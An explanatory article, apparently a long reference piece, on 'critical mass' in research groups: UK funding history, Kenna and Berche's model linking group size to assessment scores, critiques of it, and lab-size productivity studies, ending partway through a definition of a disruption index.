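# Critical mass and the minimum viable size of research groups and communities

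## What does critical mass mean for researchers?

In research policy, critical mass is the smallest number of researchers that a department or field is usually thought to need to do worthwhile work. Governments have relied on the idea for decades when deciding which universities to fund. The practical questions are how few people a line of research can have before it stops producing good work, and how few it can have before it stops altogether. A separate problem is that a line of research can keep up its numbers while the people in it slowly get worse at what they do.

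The answer depends on whether one is counting the people in a lab, a research group or a research community. A lab is one principal investigator (the senior researcher who runs it) and the students, postdocs and staff who work under them. A research group is the researchers in one discipline at one institution, and usually contains several labs. A research community is everyone, at any institution, who works on the same specialised problem with shared methods. Published work does not always distinguish between them. Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), in *Academic research groups*, use "group" for the researchers in a common discipline at one university. In their British data, these are the people, mostly permanent staff, whom a university entered under one subject in a national assessment. They add that this definition misses the structure of German universities, where a group forms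 around a single senior professor and so is much closer to a lab as defined here.

A critical mass estimated for one kind of group may not apply to another. In 1999 Peter Blood, head of physics at Cardiff, told Times Higher Education that it was very hard to achieve excellence with fewer than 20 staff. He meant a whole physics department, so his figure doesn't imply that a professor with two postdocs and three students has too small a lab, since she also has colleagues in the rest of the department. Now suppose that exactly 20 physicists in the world can build a certain kind of detector, and that each works in a different department. Each may belong to an excellent group, but none has a colleague nearby who shares the method, and if only two of them take students, the method could be lost within a generation. Blood was considering how many colleagues a department needs, and had no reason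 to consider how many teachers a community needs to keep a method in use.

The figure also varies by discipline. Berche and colleagues consider a team of five large in pure mathematics but small in experimental physics.

An alignment agenda is a line of research, with its own problem and methods, that aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The people working on an agenda form a research community, sometimes with only a handful of members, so a minimum size for a university department does not apply to them.

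### Good work, survival and skill

The quality threshold is the size below which research suffers because there are too few people. *Scale economies in academic excellence* (Hoare, 1995) collects the usual reasons for expecting such a threshold. Colleagues read early drafts, react to half-formed ideas in seminars and provide some rivalry. Expensive equipment makes sense only if enough people use it. Even academics who prefer to work alone benefit from a large department, because they have to run admissions or examinations less often and can take study leave more often.

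The survival threshold is the size a community needs to replace members who leave, retire or die. Whether a community can replace them depends more on its supervisors than on its total headcount. Supervisors are researchers who can train others to use the community's methods independently, and the community needs enough of their trainees to stay and become supervisors. A community of forty researchers with one supervisor may be in more danger than a community of ten with five.

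The skill threshold is the size a community needs to keep a skill at its present level. A community can replace every member who leaves and still be below it, if the replacements learn a little less than their teachers knew and nobody is left who can correct them.

This last danger exists mainly because papers don't contain everything a researcher knows, so a community can lose skills even when all its papers survive. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has fully written down and that people learn by working with someone who has it. An experienced experimenter knows which odd readings to ignore and which mean that the apparatus is faulty, and a theorist knows which promising approaches others have already tried without success. Little of this is published, partly because journals have no place for it and partly because those who have the skill may not be able to put it into words. A newcomer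 can pick it up over months of working beside such a person, but one who has only the papers may have to rediscover it, or may not notice that anything is missing.

Kenna and Berche (2011), in *Statistics of statisticians*, estimated a critical mass from research quality, but their data do not show what size a group needs to survive. They studied British groups in statistics and operational research and put the "lower critical mass" at nine members, give or take three, a size that groups should reach "to avoid extinction". They derived this figure from quality scores that assessors gave to 30 submissions in 2008. It is half of the upper critical mass, the size above which quality per head rises more slowly or stops rising. Below the lower critical mass, a new post adds less total strength than it would in a large group, which a funder with one post to place might well want to know. But the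 data did not cover groups that had closed, members who had left or students who had taken over. The submissions included one from Greenwich with two staff and one from Plymouth with four, both with low scores. Such groups may well be in danger, but a low score in one year is not evidence of how long a group will last.

### How the term entered research policy

The phrase comes from nuclear physics. When an atom of uranium or plutonium splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If the lump of metal is too small, too many neutrons escape through its surface before splitting another atom, and the reaction dies away. The critical mass is the smallest lump in which each split leads, on average, to at least one more. Taken literally, the comparison best fits the survival of a research group or community, with each supervisor producing, on average, at least one successor.

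Policy makers took critical mass to be about quality. Berche and colleagues complain that, read this way, the term implies that a group suddenly becomes able to sustain good research when it reaches the critical size. They find no such jump in British assessment data. Quality rises gradually with size, and the point they call the critical mass is "barely noticeable" when a group passes it. The rise slows visibly at about twice that size.

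Between 1986 and 1989 the University Grants Committee, which then divided public money among Britain's universities, commissioned national reviews of individual subjects. Many of the reviews suggested a minimum size for a department, and Hoare compiled the figures.

| Subject | Suggested minimum size of department |
|---|---|
| Veterinary education | 36 clinical staff |
| Earth sciences, teaching and research | 30 academic staff |
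| Earth sciences, honours teaching | more than 15 academic staff |
| Earth sciences, limited teaching | perhaps 6 academic staff or fewer |
| Chemistry | 20 academic staff, including 3 professors |
| Physics | 20 academic staff |
| Accountancy | 10 academic staff |
| Philosophy | 9 academic staff |
| Sociology | 8 academic staff |
| Social policy and administration | 5 academic staff |
| Dentistry | 50 undergraduates a year |

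These sizes are for departments that teach full degrees, so they reflect the needs of teaching a syllabus as well as those of research, and the dentistry figure does not count researchers. Hoare calls the estimates tentative and the evidence behind them weak and disputed. Only the chemistry reviewers also named an upper limit, of about 50 staff.

Turney reported in *Research Tier Plan Splits U.K. Scientists* that the earth sciences review group, led by the Cambridge geologist Ron Oxburgh, argued that Britain was spreading its money and equipment too thinly over 36 departments. The average department had about 16 members, and the group wanted to put most of the funds into about ten "level one" centres of up to 30 scientists each. These centres would have room for about 300 of the country's 570 academic earth scientists, and the rest would have little or no opportunity for research.

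The committee turned next to physics and chemistry, and put its first reports on the two subjects out for consultation on 28 October 1988 (Hansard, 1988). Times Higher Education reported at the time that the average physics department had just under 30 staff, well above the minimum of 20. In principle, large departments could have given up staff to bring small ones up to the minimum, but the newspaper saw no prospect of that because the whole point of the review was concentration. It also reported a warning from Downing Street that Margaret Thatcher, herself a chemist, did not think a place with neither physics nor chemistry could be called a university.

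The following year Hicks and Skea (1989), in *Is Big Really Better?*, tested the assumption on physics departments. According to Hoare, they found that Oxford and Cambridge accounted for the whole relationship between staff numbers and productivity in research papers, with no significant link among the other universities. This is awkward for the policy, since enlarging a department does not give it the other advantages of Oxford or Cambridge. The result is limited, though, because paper counts do not measure quality, and the country has so few physics departments that a statistical test could easily have missed a modest benefit of size.

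Hoare made a broader attempt using the 1992 national research assessment, which rated departments from 1 to 5. For each subject and rating, he took the size of the smallest department that had earned the rating as the minimum needed for it. He then divided each university's shortfall from top marks into two parts. He attributed the gap to size if no department of the same size or smaller had done better, and to performance otherwise. In chemical engineering, for instance, Cambridge and University College London each earned a 5 with 16 active researchers, while Birmingham got a 4 with 29 and Bradford a 3 with 31.5. Across 56 universities and 72 subjects, performance accounted for about 68 per cent of the shortfall at the median university.

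That percentage is a rough estimate, as Hoare more or less admits. One unusual entry can set the standard for a whole subject. Keele earned a 5 in general engineering by entering a single researcher, so no other engineering department could blame a lower rating on being too small. In subjects where no small department happened to excel, the method attributes too much to size. More fundamentally, it shows what a department of a given size can achieve, not what such departments usually achieve. Taken together, bigger departments did disproportionately well in 1992. Hoare's result is compatible with that, and is evidence only against the stronger claim that small departments cannot do excellent work.

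Even the big departments' advantage can be interpreted in more than one way, because the ratings were judgements. Hoare cites earlier work suggesting that panel members were more likely to know people in large departments, and that ratings bore little resemblance to output per head. Blood attributed the difficulty he described with 20 staff to the assessment process, and he had reason to. In the 1996 exercise, no physics department with fewer than 25 active researchers won either of the two top grades, and ten of the thirteen departments that won them had more than 45. Cardiff was responding by growing from 20 staff to 25. If assessors favour size and money follows their ratings, departments will grow to satisfy them, and the results of the next exercise will seem to confirm that small departments do badly.

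### Harrison's Soviet comparison

By 2003 ministers were again planning to tie research money to critical mass. Wellings (2003), in *Beware the red herring in pursuit of excellence*, objected that disciplines differ too much in their networks and equipment for one notion of critical mass to suit them all. Mark Harrison, an economist at Warwick who had studied how Soviet officials funded aircraft engine research in the 1930s and 1940s, raised a different objection. His short note *Does High-Quality Research Require "Critical Mass"?* (Harrison, 2009), written in July 2003, describes a cycle that the officials never escaped.

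The cycle began with competition. Officials announced a mission, such as a new type of engine, and many designers applied. Nobody could tell who would succeed, so officials spread the money widely. They then found it hard to stop a project, because that meant admitting they had wasted money, and meanwhile the early work opened new possibilities that also needed funds. Costs rose with few results until the higher authorities lost patience, declared that money had gone to too many small efforts, and ordered officials to concentrate it on fewer. Officials then had to choose which projects to end, and they often chose badly, from ignorance or because some designers were better at lobbying than at research. The surviving projects became monopolies, so their costs rose and their output fell. Once people saw this, they rediscovered the case for competition, and the cycle started again.

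Harrison saw the same pattern in Britain, though nobody there was shot for a faulty design. He argues that neither a market nor a bureaucracy has a good test of the value of such research, so each policy lasts only until its failures become obvious. The note offers no figures, and secret military engineering under Stalin was very different from the work of a university history department. Harrison doesn't claim to know whether critical mass exists or how large it is. His point is about the people who must decide without knowing, and it would hold even if a threshold existed, as long as they had no reliable way to find it.

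He also predicted that within five or ten years a minister would declare concentration a mistake and spread the money out, and that within ten or fifteen another would be making speeches about critical mass. Events followed roughly that course, though faster and with less drama. According to *Funding selectivity concentration and excellence* (2014), by the British higher education think tank HEPI, new assessment methods and a new funding logic kept the principle of rewarding quality but stopped protecting concentration. In December 2009 the funders announced new weightings, to apply from 2010–11, which shifted money back towards the five top-performing institutions. Kenna and Berche report that work in the highest category now earned nine times as much as work two categories below, up from seven times. They attribute the change to lobbying by the larger universities, which is close to what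 Harrison described among Soviet designers.

By March 2011, critical mass was again the guiding principle of the research councils in social science. In *Academic Funding* (2011), a Social Science Space writer asked how anyone had tested it. A 2010 report by the consultancy Evidence, cited by Kenna and Berche, defined critical mass as the minimum size for effective performance. It found that larger units tended to have higher citation impact, but it did not identify the minimum. Berche and colleagues date the first measurable definition, which is their own, to about the same time.

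## Is there a group size below which research quality suffers?

In British research assessments, small groups have on average scored worse than large ones, and in some disciplines much worse. It is harder to establish whether there is a particular size below which quality suffers. The best-known attempt to find one is by the statistical physicists Ralph Kenna of Coventry University and Bertrand Berche of the University of Nancy. Statistical physics explains how a large collection of particles behaves from the interactions between them, and *The extensive nature of group quality* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) applies the same approach to researchers.

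### From pairs of colleagues to a bent line

If a group is no more than the sum of its members, a group of N people with average strength a has a total strength S = aN. The quality per head is then s = S/N = a. Large groups would therefore do more research than small ones, but of the same average quality.

Kenna and Berche add the benefit that researchers get from working with each other. Each of the N members can pair up with N − 1 others, and since this counts every pair twice, there are N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. Four people make 6 pairs, and eight people make 28. If each pair adds an average strength b, the total becomes

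S = aN + bN(N − 1)/2

and the quality per head becomes

s = a + b(N − 1)/2.

Quality per head now rises in a straight line, by b/2 for every person who joins.

It can't rise like this for ever, because nobody can work closely with an unlimited number of colleagues. Kenna and Berche call the limit N_c, the upper critical mass, and assume that a group larger than N_c breaks up into subgroups. Say that these have m members each on average, and that each pair of subgroups adds a strength β by working together. There are N/m subgroups, and the quality per head is

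s = a + b(m − 1)/2 + (β/2m)(N/m − 1).

Only the last term still grows with N, and it grows slowly. Its slope is β/2m². Kenna and Berche take m to be a fixed fraction of N_c, so the slope should be close to zero in disciplines where N_c is large.

The model therefore consists of two straight lines, a steep one up to N_c and a shallow one after it:

s = a₁ + b₁N for groups up to N_c

s = a₂ + b₂N for larger groups.

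The formulas do not require the two lines to meet. If a group that reached N_c split into halves that ignored each other, everyone would lose about half their links and quality would drop. Kenna and Berche assume no such drop, which is reasonable if groups loosen gradually as they grow.

### Why the lower critical mass is half the upper one

An example with invented numbers shows where the second threshold comes from. Let s = 10 + 3N for groups of up to 12 people, and let it stay at 46 in larger groups. The model gives the formula for the smaller groups if each person contributes 13 alone and each pair adds 6. The table shows how much one more person adds to the total strength of groups of different sizes.

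| Size before | Total strength before | Total strength after | Added by the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88 | 125 | 37 |
| 5 | 125 | 168 | 43 |
| 6 | 168 | 217 | 49 |
| 8 | 272 | 333 | 61 |
| 11 | 473 | 552 | 79 |
| 20 | 920 | 966 | 46 |

A newcomer to the group of 4 adds 37 to its total quality, with 13 of their own and 24 from four new links. In the group of 8, a newcomer forms eight links and adds 61. In the group of 20, quality per head no longer changes with size, so one more person adds the average of 46. A funder with one post to give would do best to place it in the group of 11. The group of 20 would be a better choice than a group of 4 or 5, but a worse one than any group of 6 to 11.

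A newcomer to a small group of N people creates N links. In a large group each member has about N_c links, but every link is shared by two people, so an extra member adds only about N_c/2 links. A newcomer therefore adds as many links to the small group as to the large one when N reaches N_c/2, which is about 6 when N_c is 12. Kenna and Berche call this size the lower critical mass, N_k.

Total strength rises at a rate of a₁ + 2b₁N on the steep line and a₂ + 2b₂N on the shallow one. The two rates are equal when N = (a₂ − a₁)/[2(b₁ − b₂)], which is half of N_c = (a₂ − a₁)/(b₁ − b₂), the group size at which the lines cross.

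This calculation uses the same N for both groups, although the large group has more members. That makes no difference when the second line is flat, as in the example, but the rule can be quite inaccurate when the line still rises. For applied mathematics, Kenna and Berche put the lines at roughly s = 5 + 2.5N and s = 32 + 0.4N. With those values, a new post in a group of 30 adds about 56 points, and a small group needs about ten members, not six, before a post there adds as much. The fitted values have wide margins of error, so ten is no more precise an estimate than six.

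The same reasoning applies to moving existing staff. In the example, moving one person from a large group to the group of 8 raises the combined strength by 15, while moving them to the group of 4 lowers it by 9. A planner could instead move eight people from a very large group into the group of 4, or close the group of 4 and send its members to the large one. Either change raises the combined strength by 96, because everyone ends up in a group with a quality of 46. When Kenna and Berche advise a group below N_k to grow to avoid extinction, they mean that a planner might merge it into a larger group to get the most from a fixed number of staff.

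### The scores from 2008

In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) fitted the model to the results of Britain's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise. Universities chose which staff to enter in each of 67 subjects, and each full-time researcher put forward four publications or other pieces of work. Panels of academics judged what share of a group's research was world-leading, internationally excellent, internationally recognised, nationally recognised or below that. The panels also judged the group's research environment and its prizes and other honours, which together made up 30 per cent of the result in mathematics and computing and 25 per cent in biology, according to *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines* (Kenna and Berche, 2010).

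They combined the grades into a single score using England's 2009 formula for distributing research money. World-leading work counts in full, the second grade counts three-sevenths, the third counts one-seventh, and the rest counts for nothing. A group with 20 per cent of its work in the top grade, 40 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third would score about 41 out of 100.

N is the number of full-time equivalent staff the university entered. University Alliance's *Funding research excellence* (2011), which analyses the same exercise, describes these staff as principal investigators. A physics group with an N of 13 may therefore contain about thirteen labs, and several times as many people including students and postdocs.

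In applied mathematics, the 45 groups ranged in size from 1 to 80.3 staff. The best-fitting pair of lines bends at 12.5 staff, give or take 1.8, with 16 groups below that size and 29 above. Size accounts for about 74 per cent of the variation in scores, so the scores are spread about half as widely around the fitted lines as around the overall average. This is a strong relationship, given how many other things might affect a group's research.

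The table gives N_k for a selection of disciplines. The last column is the probability of finding a change in slope at least as large as the one observed if there were no bend. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a bend.

| Discipline | Groups | N_k | Variation explained | Probability if no bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or fewer | 29% | no bend found |
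| French, German, Dutch and Scandinavian languages | 62 | 3.2 ± 0.4 | 50% | 0.004 |
| Economics | 35 | 5.3 ± 1.4 | 59% | 0.091 |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 74% | below 0.001 |
| Sociology | 39 | 7.0 ± 1.6 | 51% | 0.086 |
| Philosophy and theology | 80 | 9.5 ± 1.5 | 50% | below 0.001 |
| Biology | 51 | 10.4 ± 1.6 | 54% | below 0.001 |
| Physics | 42 | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 53% | 0.003 |
| Geography, earth and environmental sciences | 90 | 15.2 ± 1.4 | 66% | below 0.001 |
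| Chemistry | 31 | 18.1 ± 6.4 | 62% | 0.206 |
| Medical sciences | 82 | 20.4 ± 4.0 | 28% | 0.006 |
| Computer science, lowest estimate | 81 | 5.6 ± 2.4 | 41% | 0.252 |
| Computer science, middle estimate | 81 | 16.3 ± 4.3 | 43% | 0.014 |
| Computer science, highest estimate | 81 | 24.6 ± 5.0 | 45% | 0.007 |

The values for chemistry, philosophy and sociology are close to the minimum sizes suggested in the subject reviews of the 1980s, but the value for physics is well below the suggested minimum. The agreement may be partly luck, because the reviewers also allowed for teaching. Small changes in method have little effect on the estimates. For example, using England's 2010 funding weights instead of those for 2009 changes N_k from 6.2 to 6.3 for applied mathematics and from 12.7 to 12.6 for physics.

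### How firm are the bends?

The evidence for a bend in the relationship between group size and quality is weak in chemistry. The smallest group had ten members, so there is little evidence about smaller groups, and a single straight line explains nearly as much of the variation (60 per cent) as two lines do (62 per cent). The figure of 18.1 is the group size at which a bend fits the data best, but the data are also consistent with quality rising steadily with size. In economics and sociology, the evidence for a bend also falls short of the usual standard, though not by much.

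In computer science, by contrast, three possible bends fit the data about equally well. Kenna and Berche suggest that the subject is several disciplines with different working habits. That may be right, since theorists and people who build large systems need different numbers of colleagues. But nobody divided the groups by type to check, and until someone does, a computer science department can't tell whether its lower critical mass is 6 or 25.

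In pure mathematics, quality rises gently with size across the whole range, with no bend, much as it does among large groups in applied mathematics. Kenna and Berche infer that every group was already past N_c. The smallest had four members, so they put N_c at 4 or fewer and N_k at 2 or fewer. This fits the way pure mathematicians work, usually alone or with one co-author. But the inference assumes that the model applies to pure mathematics, and the missing bend could instead mean that it doesn't.

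They also left out engineering because they saw no clear pattern in it. They got a usable result for statistics and operational research only after dropping the subject's largest entry, a joint one from two Edinburgh universities, and even then the evidence for a bend was weak. Berche and colleagues wrote in 2015 that no quantitative evidence contradicted the model, but engineering at least doesn't support it.

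A more serious difficulty is that a smooth curve fits almost as well, and if the true relationship is smooth, there may be no critical mass. In applied mathematics, the two lines explain 74.2 per cent of the variation. A logarithmic curve, which rises quickly at first and then ever more slowly, explains 72.8 per cent with fewer parameters. In statistics, a cubic curve fits slightly better than the two lines. Kenna and Berche prefer the lines because they follow from a theory of how people interact, and say they know of no way to derive critical masses from the alternatives.

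Funders would have to reach a different conclusion if the logarithmic curve were correct. Kenna and Berche (2011), in *Critical masses for academic research groups*, recommend helping medium-sized groups to reach N_c instead of concentrating money in the largest. That advice depends on the sudden change of slope, which makes a new post worth less just above N_c than just below it. On the logarithmic curve, a post always adds more strength to the bigger group, even though quality per head rises very little. Kenna and Berche acknowledge that without a bend their reasoning would favour the largest group until only one was left. Whether the analysis supports spreading staff out or extreme concentration therefore depends on a difference in fit of about one and a half percentage points.

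The French marks were too coarse to show a bend, as Kenna and Berche say, so N_c and N_k rest on British data alone. AERES, then the French evaluation agency, gave a single mark to groupings that could contain several teams of different quality. It covered a quarter of the country each year, and its 2008 results took in 41 institutions, only ten of them traditional universities. Kenna and Berche converted the French grades to the British scale and measured both countries' sizes and scores by their distance from the average. The two sets of points then overlapped, both in the life sciences and in the mathematical and physical sciences, which is some evidence that larger units score better in France too.

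### Why might quality level off?

Berche and colleagues offer an explanation from psychology. Robin Dunbar, who studies the evolution of social behaviour, found that primate species with a larger neocortex tend to live in larger groups. He extended the pattern to human brains and estimated that a person can keep up stable relationships with about 150 others. Berche and colleagues regard N_c as a Dunbar number for researchers, the largest number of colleagues with whom someone can work meaningfully. Kenna told Times Higher Education that he thought nobody in a department of 80 could meaningfully interact with 79 other people (Jump, 2012, *Do too many researchers spoil the outcome?*).

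A limit set by the brain on how many colleagues a researcher can communicate with should not vary much between disciplines, but N_c runs from 4 or fewer in pure mathematics to 48 in business and management. Kenna rejected the suggestion that pure mathematicians can't communicate with more than four people. He thought mathematics differed from physics because experiments often need many people. If so, N_c in some subjects measures how many colleagues the work requires, and a mathematician stops benefiting after three or four because the work needs no more.

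The other comparison is with the Ringelmann effect, named after a French agricultural engineer who published his finding in 1913 that each person contributes less as a team grows. Psychologists have put this down to lower motivation, the difficulty of coordinating a larger team, or both. Kenna and Berche favour the coordination explanation, and point out that the pattern is milder among researchers, whose quality per head rises more slowly or levels off in large groups rather than falling.

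There is no direct evidence for either comparison, because the assessment did not record who talked to whom. Berche and colleagues note that some of the best physics groups were only slightly larger than N_c. Lancaster, with 26 staff, had the highest score in 2008, while Cambridge was the largest with 141. They think the high-scoring groups just above N_c may be unusually cohesive, with everyone still in touch despite the group's size. This is plausible, but they identified the groups by their high scores, and nobody measured cohesion separately.

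Shaun Hendy, then deputy director of a New Zealand institute for materials research, argued in the NZ Herald that the levelling off might come from the marking scheme. A panel can't give a paper more than the top grade, however far ahead of the field it is, so the differences between the best groups disappear. In his own studies of patents, networks of tens of thousands of inventors were more productive than networks of thousands, with no sign of a limit, though such networks are very different from university departments. The ceiling on grades could well make the line look flatter than it should, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Large physics groups level off at about 40 points out of 100, so much more of their work could still reach the top grade.

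### What later assessments can add

Britain repeated the exercise in 2014 and 2021 as the Research Excellence Framework, but no one seems to have published new values of N_c or N_k from either. The 2014 organisers merged the 67 subjects into 36, combining pure mathematics, applied mathematics and statistics. A single bend fitted to all three would mean little if their critical masses differ as much as the 2008 results suggest. Berche and colleagues therefore kept using the older data.

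The closest thing to a re-test is Kenna's *Two cultures* (2020), which plotted the 2014 results for 53 groups in mathematical sciences. Larger groups again tended to score better. However, Kenna used a different measure, the percentage of papers in the top two grades, and drew a smooth S-shaped curve through the points instead of two lines. Because the curve has no sharp bend, it can't confirm the threshold.

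Kenna's account also shows how hard it had become to know a group's size. Coventry entered seven applied mathematicians in the 2008 assessment and scored below average. The university accepted Kenna and Berche's analysis and hired more. By 2014 more than 15 people were contributing to the group's research, but managers entered only nine because they cared more about rankings than about the money a larger entry would have brought. Panels put 87 per cent of the papers in the top two grades, and by Kenna's reckoning the group did better relative to its size than any other in the country. For a theory about colleagues helping each other, though, the relevant size was more than 15. Choosing which nine people to enter probably also raised the score.

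Coventry was not unusual: education departments entered only 34 per cent of their eligible staff in 2014, according to Kelly in *The end of the line?*. A new rule gave universities another reason to adjust the numbers, because entering more staff meant supplying more case studies of practical impact. Research Professional News found a spike in 2014 submissions just below each staff threshold that was absent in 2008. For 2021 universities had to enter everyone with significant responsibility for research, but Kerridge, in *Peaks in submission sizes suggest rule changes did not stop institutional gaming*, shows that the spikes remained. A department of 20 could avoid a third case study by persuading one person to go part-time. Changes like these make the later data poorly suited to finding a group size at which the relationship between size and quality changes.

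### Are groups below N_k in danger?

Kenna describes the lower critical mass as the smallest size at which a group is viable in the long term. A single year's scores can't show long-term viability, either in statistics or in these other disciplines. The only survival data Kenna and Berche cite come from a study of co-authors in condensed matter physics by Palla and colleagues. Teams with more than about 20 members differed from smaller ones in how long they lasted, which Kenna and Berche find consistent with their N_c of 25 for physics. But they consider a group vulnerable below N_k, which is about 13, so the match is with the wrong threshold. A network of co-authors is also not a university group, and may break up simply because a project has ended.

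They also suggest that chemistry has no very small groups because most have already "petered out". Perhaps they have, but small groups can be missing from an assessment for other reasons. Kelly counts 103 education departments in the 1996 exercise and 76 in 2014. In 2021, when universities could no longer choose which researchers to enter, the number rose to 83. Some of the departments missing in 2014 had probably existed all along. To test whether groups below N_k die sooner, someone would have to follow named groups over several exercises and find out what happened to those that dropped out.

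### Do good groups simply grow?

Even as an account of quality, the model depends on size being the cause. Good groups could instead become large because they win money and attract applicants. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but argue that it can't be the main explanation. If success made groups grow without limit, they say, quality and size should rise together until groups approached the maximum score of 100. The line relating the two bends long before that, which they attribute to a limit on communication.

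The argument deals with only one version of the alternative. Suppose half of all new groups have a quality of 20 and half a quality of 50, colleagues do not affect each other's quality, and only the good groups can raise the money to grow. The smallest groups will then average 35. The average will rise with group size as poor groups become rarer, and level off at 50 once there are none, even without any limit on communication.

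University Alliance, which represented 23 universities, put forward an explanation of this kind in 2011. It had commissioned the consultancy Evidence to analyse eight subjects from the 2008 exercise. Small groups ranged from poor to excellent, while very few large groups were poor. The consultants proposed that good small groups grow and that poor large ones lose resources and shrink. The Alliance, which was arguing against further concentration of funds, claimed in the foreword that the report "demonstrates conclusively" that quality drives size. The consultants called this a hypothesis, and they used the same snapshot as Kenna and Berche.

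They also looked at other measures of performance, and found no significant relationship between a group's size and its number of papers per head, and in most subjects no clear relationship between size and citations. If having more colleagues improves research, we might expect larger groups to do better on these measures. Berche and colleagues would answer that citations are a poor guide to quality. In physics, the correlation between a group's citation score and the panel's score was only 0.48. But if larger groups do better in panel scores and on hardly any other measure, the difference might also come from how the panels score groups.

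Part of the rise in scores with group size probably comes from how the panels marked, because they scored the research environment as well as the research. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) summarises a study by Pinar and Unlu of 1,790 environment scores from 2014. Larger groups scored higher in 28 of 36 subjects, even after accounting for research income. Groups from the older research universities, and groups with a member on the panel, also tended to score higher than their size and income would predict. Environment made up only a fifth of the 2008 score in mathematics and biology, so it can't explain the whole rise, but panels that favour familiar names when scoring environments may also favour them when reading papers.

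Kenna and Berche reply that such a bias would make scores keep rising with size, and that it is unlikely to be the same in philosophy as in physics. Neither point is decisive. A panel may know a department of 25 as well as it knows one of 60, in which case the advantage would level off. Size also has benefits unrelated to conversation. *Big fish and small ponds* (2022) mentions a larger pool of candidates, better infrastructure and more success in attracting funds. A small group might therefore gain as much from a shared laboratory or a better appointments process as from three new colleagues. To find out how much colleagues themselves matter, studies must follow the same researchers before and after they lose some colleagues, preferably when the departures are unrelated to the quality of the work.

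## Does having more colleagues make each researcher better?

Colleagues can work in the same lab, write papers together or have offices in the same department, and these different kinds of colleagues may not help a researcher equally. Most studies of labs and teams compare different researchers, so they have the same weakness as the assessment scores, which is that good researchers may attract colleagues. A few studies avoid this problem by following researchers who lost colleagues to dismissal or death.

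### What does one more lab member add?

In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) counted the people and papers in 398 British life-science labs. They emailed principal investigators in the biology departments that entered the 2008 assessment and asked how many postdocs, PhD students, technicians and other staff worked under them. They then looked up each investigator's papers from the previous five years. The average lab had 7.3 members, including the investigator, and produced 22 papers. Labs ranged from one person to 31, and from no papers to 177.

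Larger labs published more papers, but not in proportion to their size. The number of papers rose roughly as lab size to the power 0.57, so a lab twice the size of another published about 48 per cent more on average. This looks like inefficiency, as if each newcomer added less than the one before.

A second analysis of the same labs points to a different explanation. Cook and colleagues fitted a straight line to the number of papers against lab size. They found that an investigator working alone produces about 10.1 papers in five years, and that each further member adds about 1.9, regardless of the lab's size. The curves they tried did not fit significantly better.

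The two results are compatible because a larger lab divides the investigator's ten papers among more people. The table shows what the straight line implies for labs of different sizes.

| Lab members, including the investigator | Papers in five years | Papers per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 23.4 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 38.6 | 2.4 |

Growing from four members to eight raises a group's output by 48 per cent, as the power law predicts. Papers per member fall from 4.0 to 2.9, even though the eighth person adds as much as the second did.

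In Kenna and Berche's model, each newcomer to a small group adds more than the last, but in the lab study the eighth person adds no more than the second. David Currie, who refereed the study, wrote in the article's *Review History* (PeerJ, 2015) that he found no sign of a similar effect in its results, and so no advantage in concentrating money in individual labs. The model could still be right about departments, where the links are between labs.

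Larger labs did slightly better on two rough measures of quality. Doubling a lab's size went with about 9 per cent more citations per paper and an average impact factor about 7 per cent higher for the journals it published in. Impact factor reflects how often other papers cite a journal's typical article. But size explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in either measure, so it is almost no help in predicting how good a lab's papers are.

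A postdoc added about 3.5 papers over the five years and a PhD student about 1.5. These figures apply only to people joining a lab that already has an investigator, because nobody in the data worked without one. Currie pointed out that investigators may do less of their own research as their labs grow. If so, a student contributes more than 1.5 papers, but some replace papers the investigator would otherwise have written.

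Cook and colleagues conclude that funders would get more papers by supporting more investigators with small labs. A new investigator adds about ten papers and a new lab member about two, so the lab member is better value only if they cost less than a fifth as much. They doubt that British postdocs and students cost that little. They also accept that some research needs a large lab, and that appointing more investigators would probably lower their average quality.

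This argument depends heavily on the ten papers, and the survey may have exaggerated that number. Cook and colleagues wrote to 2,849 investigators and could use 398 replies, which is 14 per cent (the article gives 10). The true reply rate must be somewhat higher, because they left out anyone who had changed institution in the previous five years. Currie asked them to report that rate separately, but the published article doesn't.

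Cook and colleagues suspect that investigators with small or unproductive labs were less likely to reply, so the low reply rate may have biased the results. If those who didn't reply tended to have labs that were both small and unproductive, the small labs in the sample are more productive than small labs in general. The fitted line then starts too high and rises too slowly, which makes the case for small labs look stronger than it is.

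The timing of the survey could also flatten the line and raise its starting point. The survey counted lab members on a single day, while the papers came from the previous five years. An investigator whose three postdocs had just left would count as working alone but still get credit for all their papers. On the other hand, investigators who publish a lot can win grants and hire more people, which would make the line too steep.

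Most earlier studies found that people in larger labs don't publish more per head. According to Cook and colleagues, research in Germany, France and Mexico found that output per head fell as labs grew. Cohen (1981), in *Publication rate as a function of laboratory size*, found that the number of papers rose in proportion to lab size at three biomedical research institutions. Seglen and Aksnes (2000) found the same among Norwegian microbiologists. In these two studies, an investigator has little or no advantage in output over other lab members, which is hard to reconcile with the ten-paper advantage reported in Britain. Cook and colleagues think Cohen may have had too little data from each institution to detect such an advantage.

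Other researchers have claimed to find an ideal lab size, but Cook and colleagues consider the statistical support for these claims limited. The claim that has influenced policy came from Jeremy Berg, a former director at the US National Institutes of Health, who found that the number of papers rose with a lab's funding up to about $750,000 a year and then fell. The agency later required an additional review of grants to well-funded labs, although Berg had given no statistical evidence that the peak was real.

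### Do small teams do a different kind of work?

A paper's authors form another kind of group, which may include people from several labs and last only as long as the project. Wu, Wang and Evans compared the teams behind more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017; later version in *Nature*, 2019). Papers by larger teams received slightly more citations, but those by smaller teams scored higher on an index of disruption.

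The index depends on what later researchers cite. Let F be the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references. Let B be the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite its references but not the paper. Then

D = (F − B)/(F + B + R).

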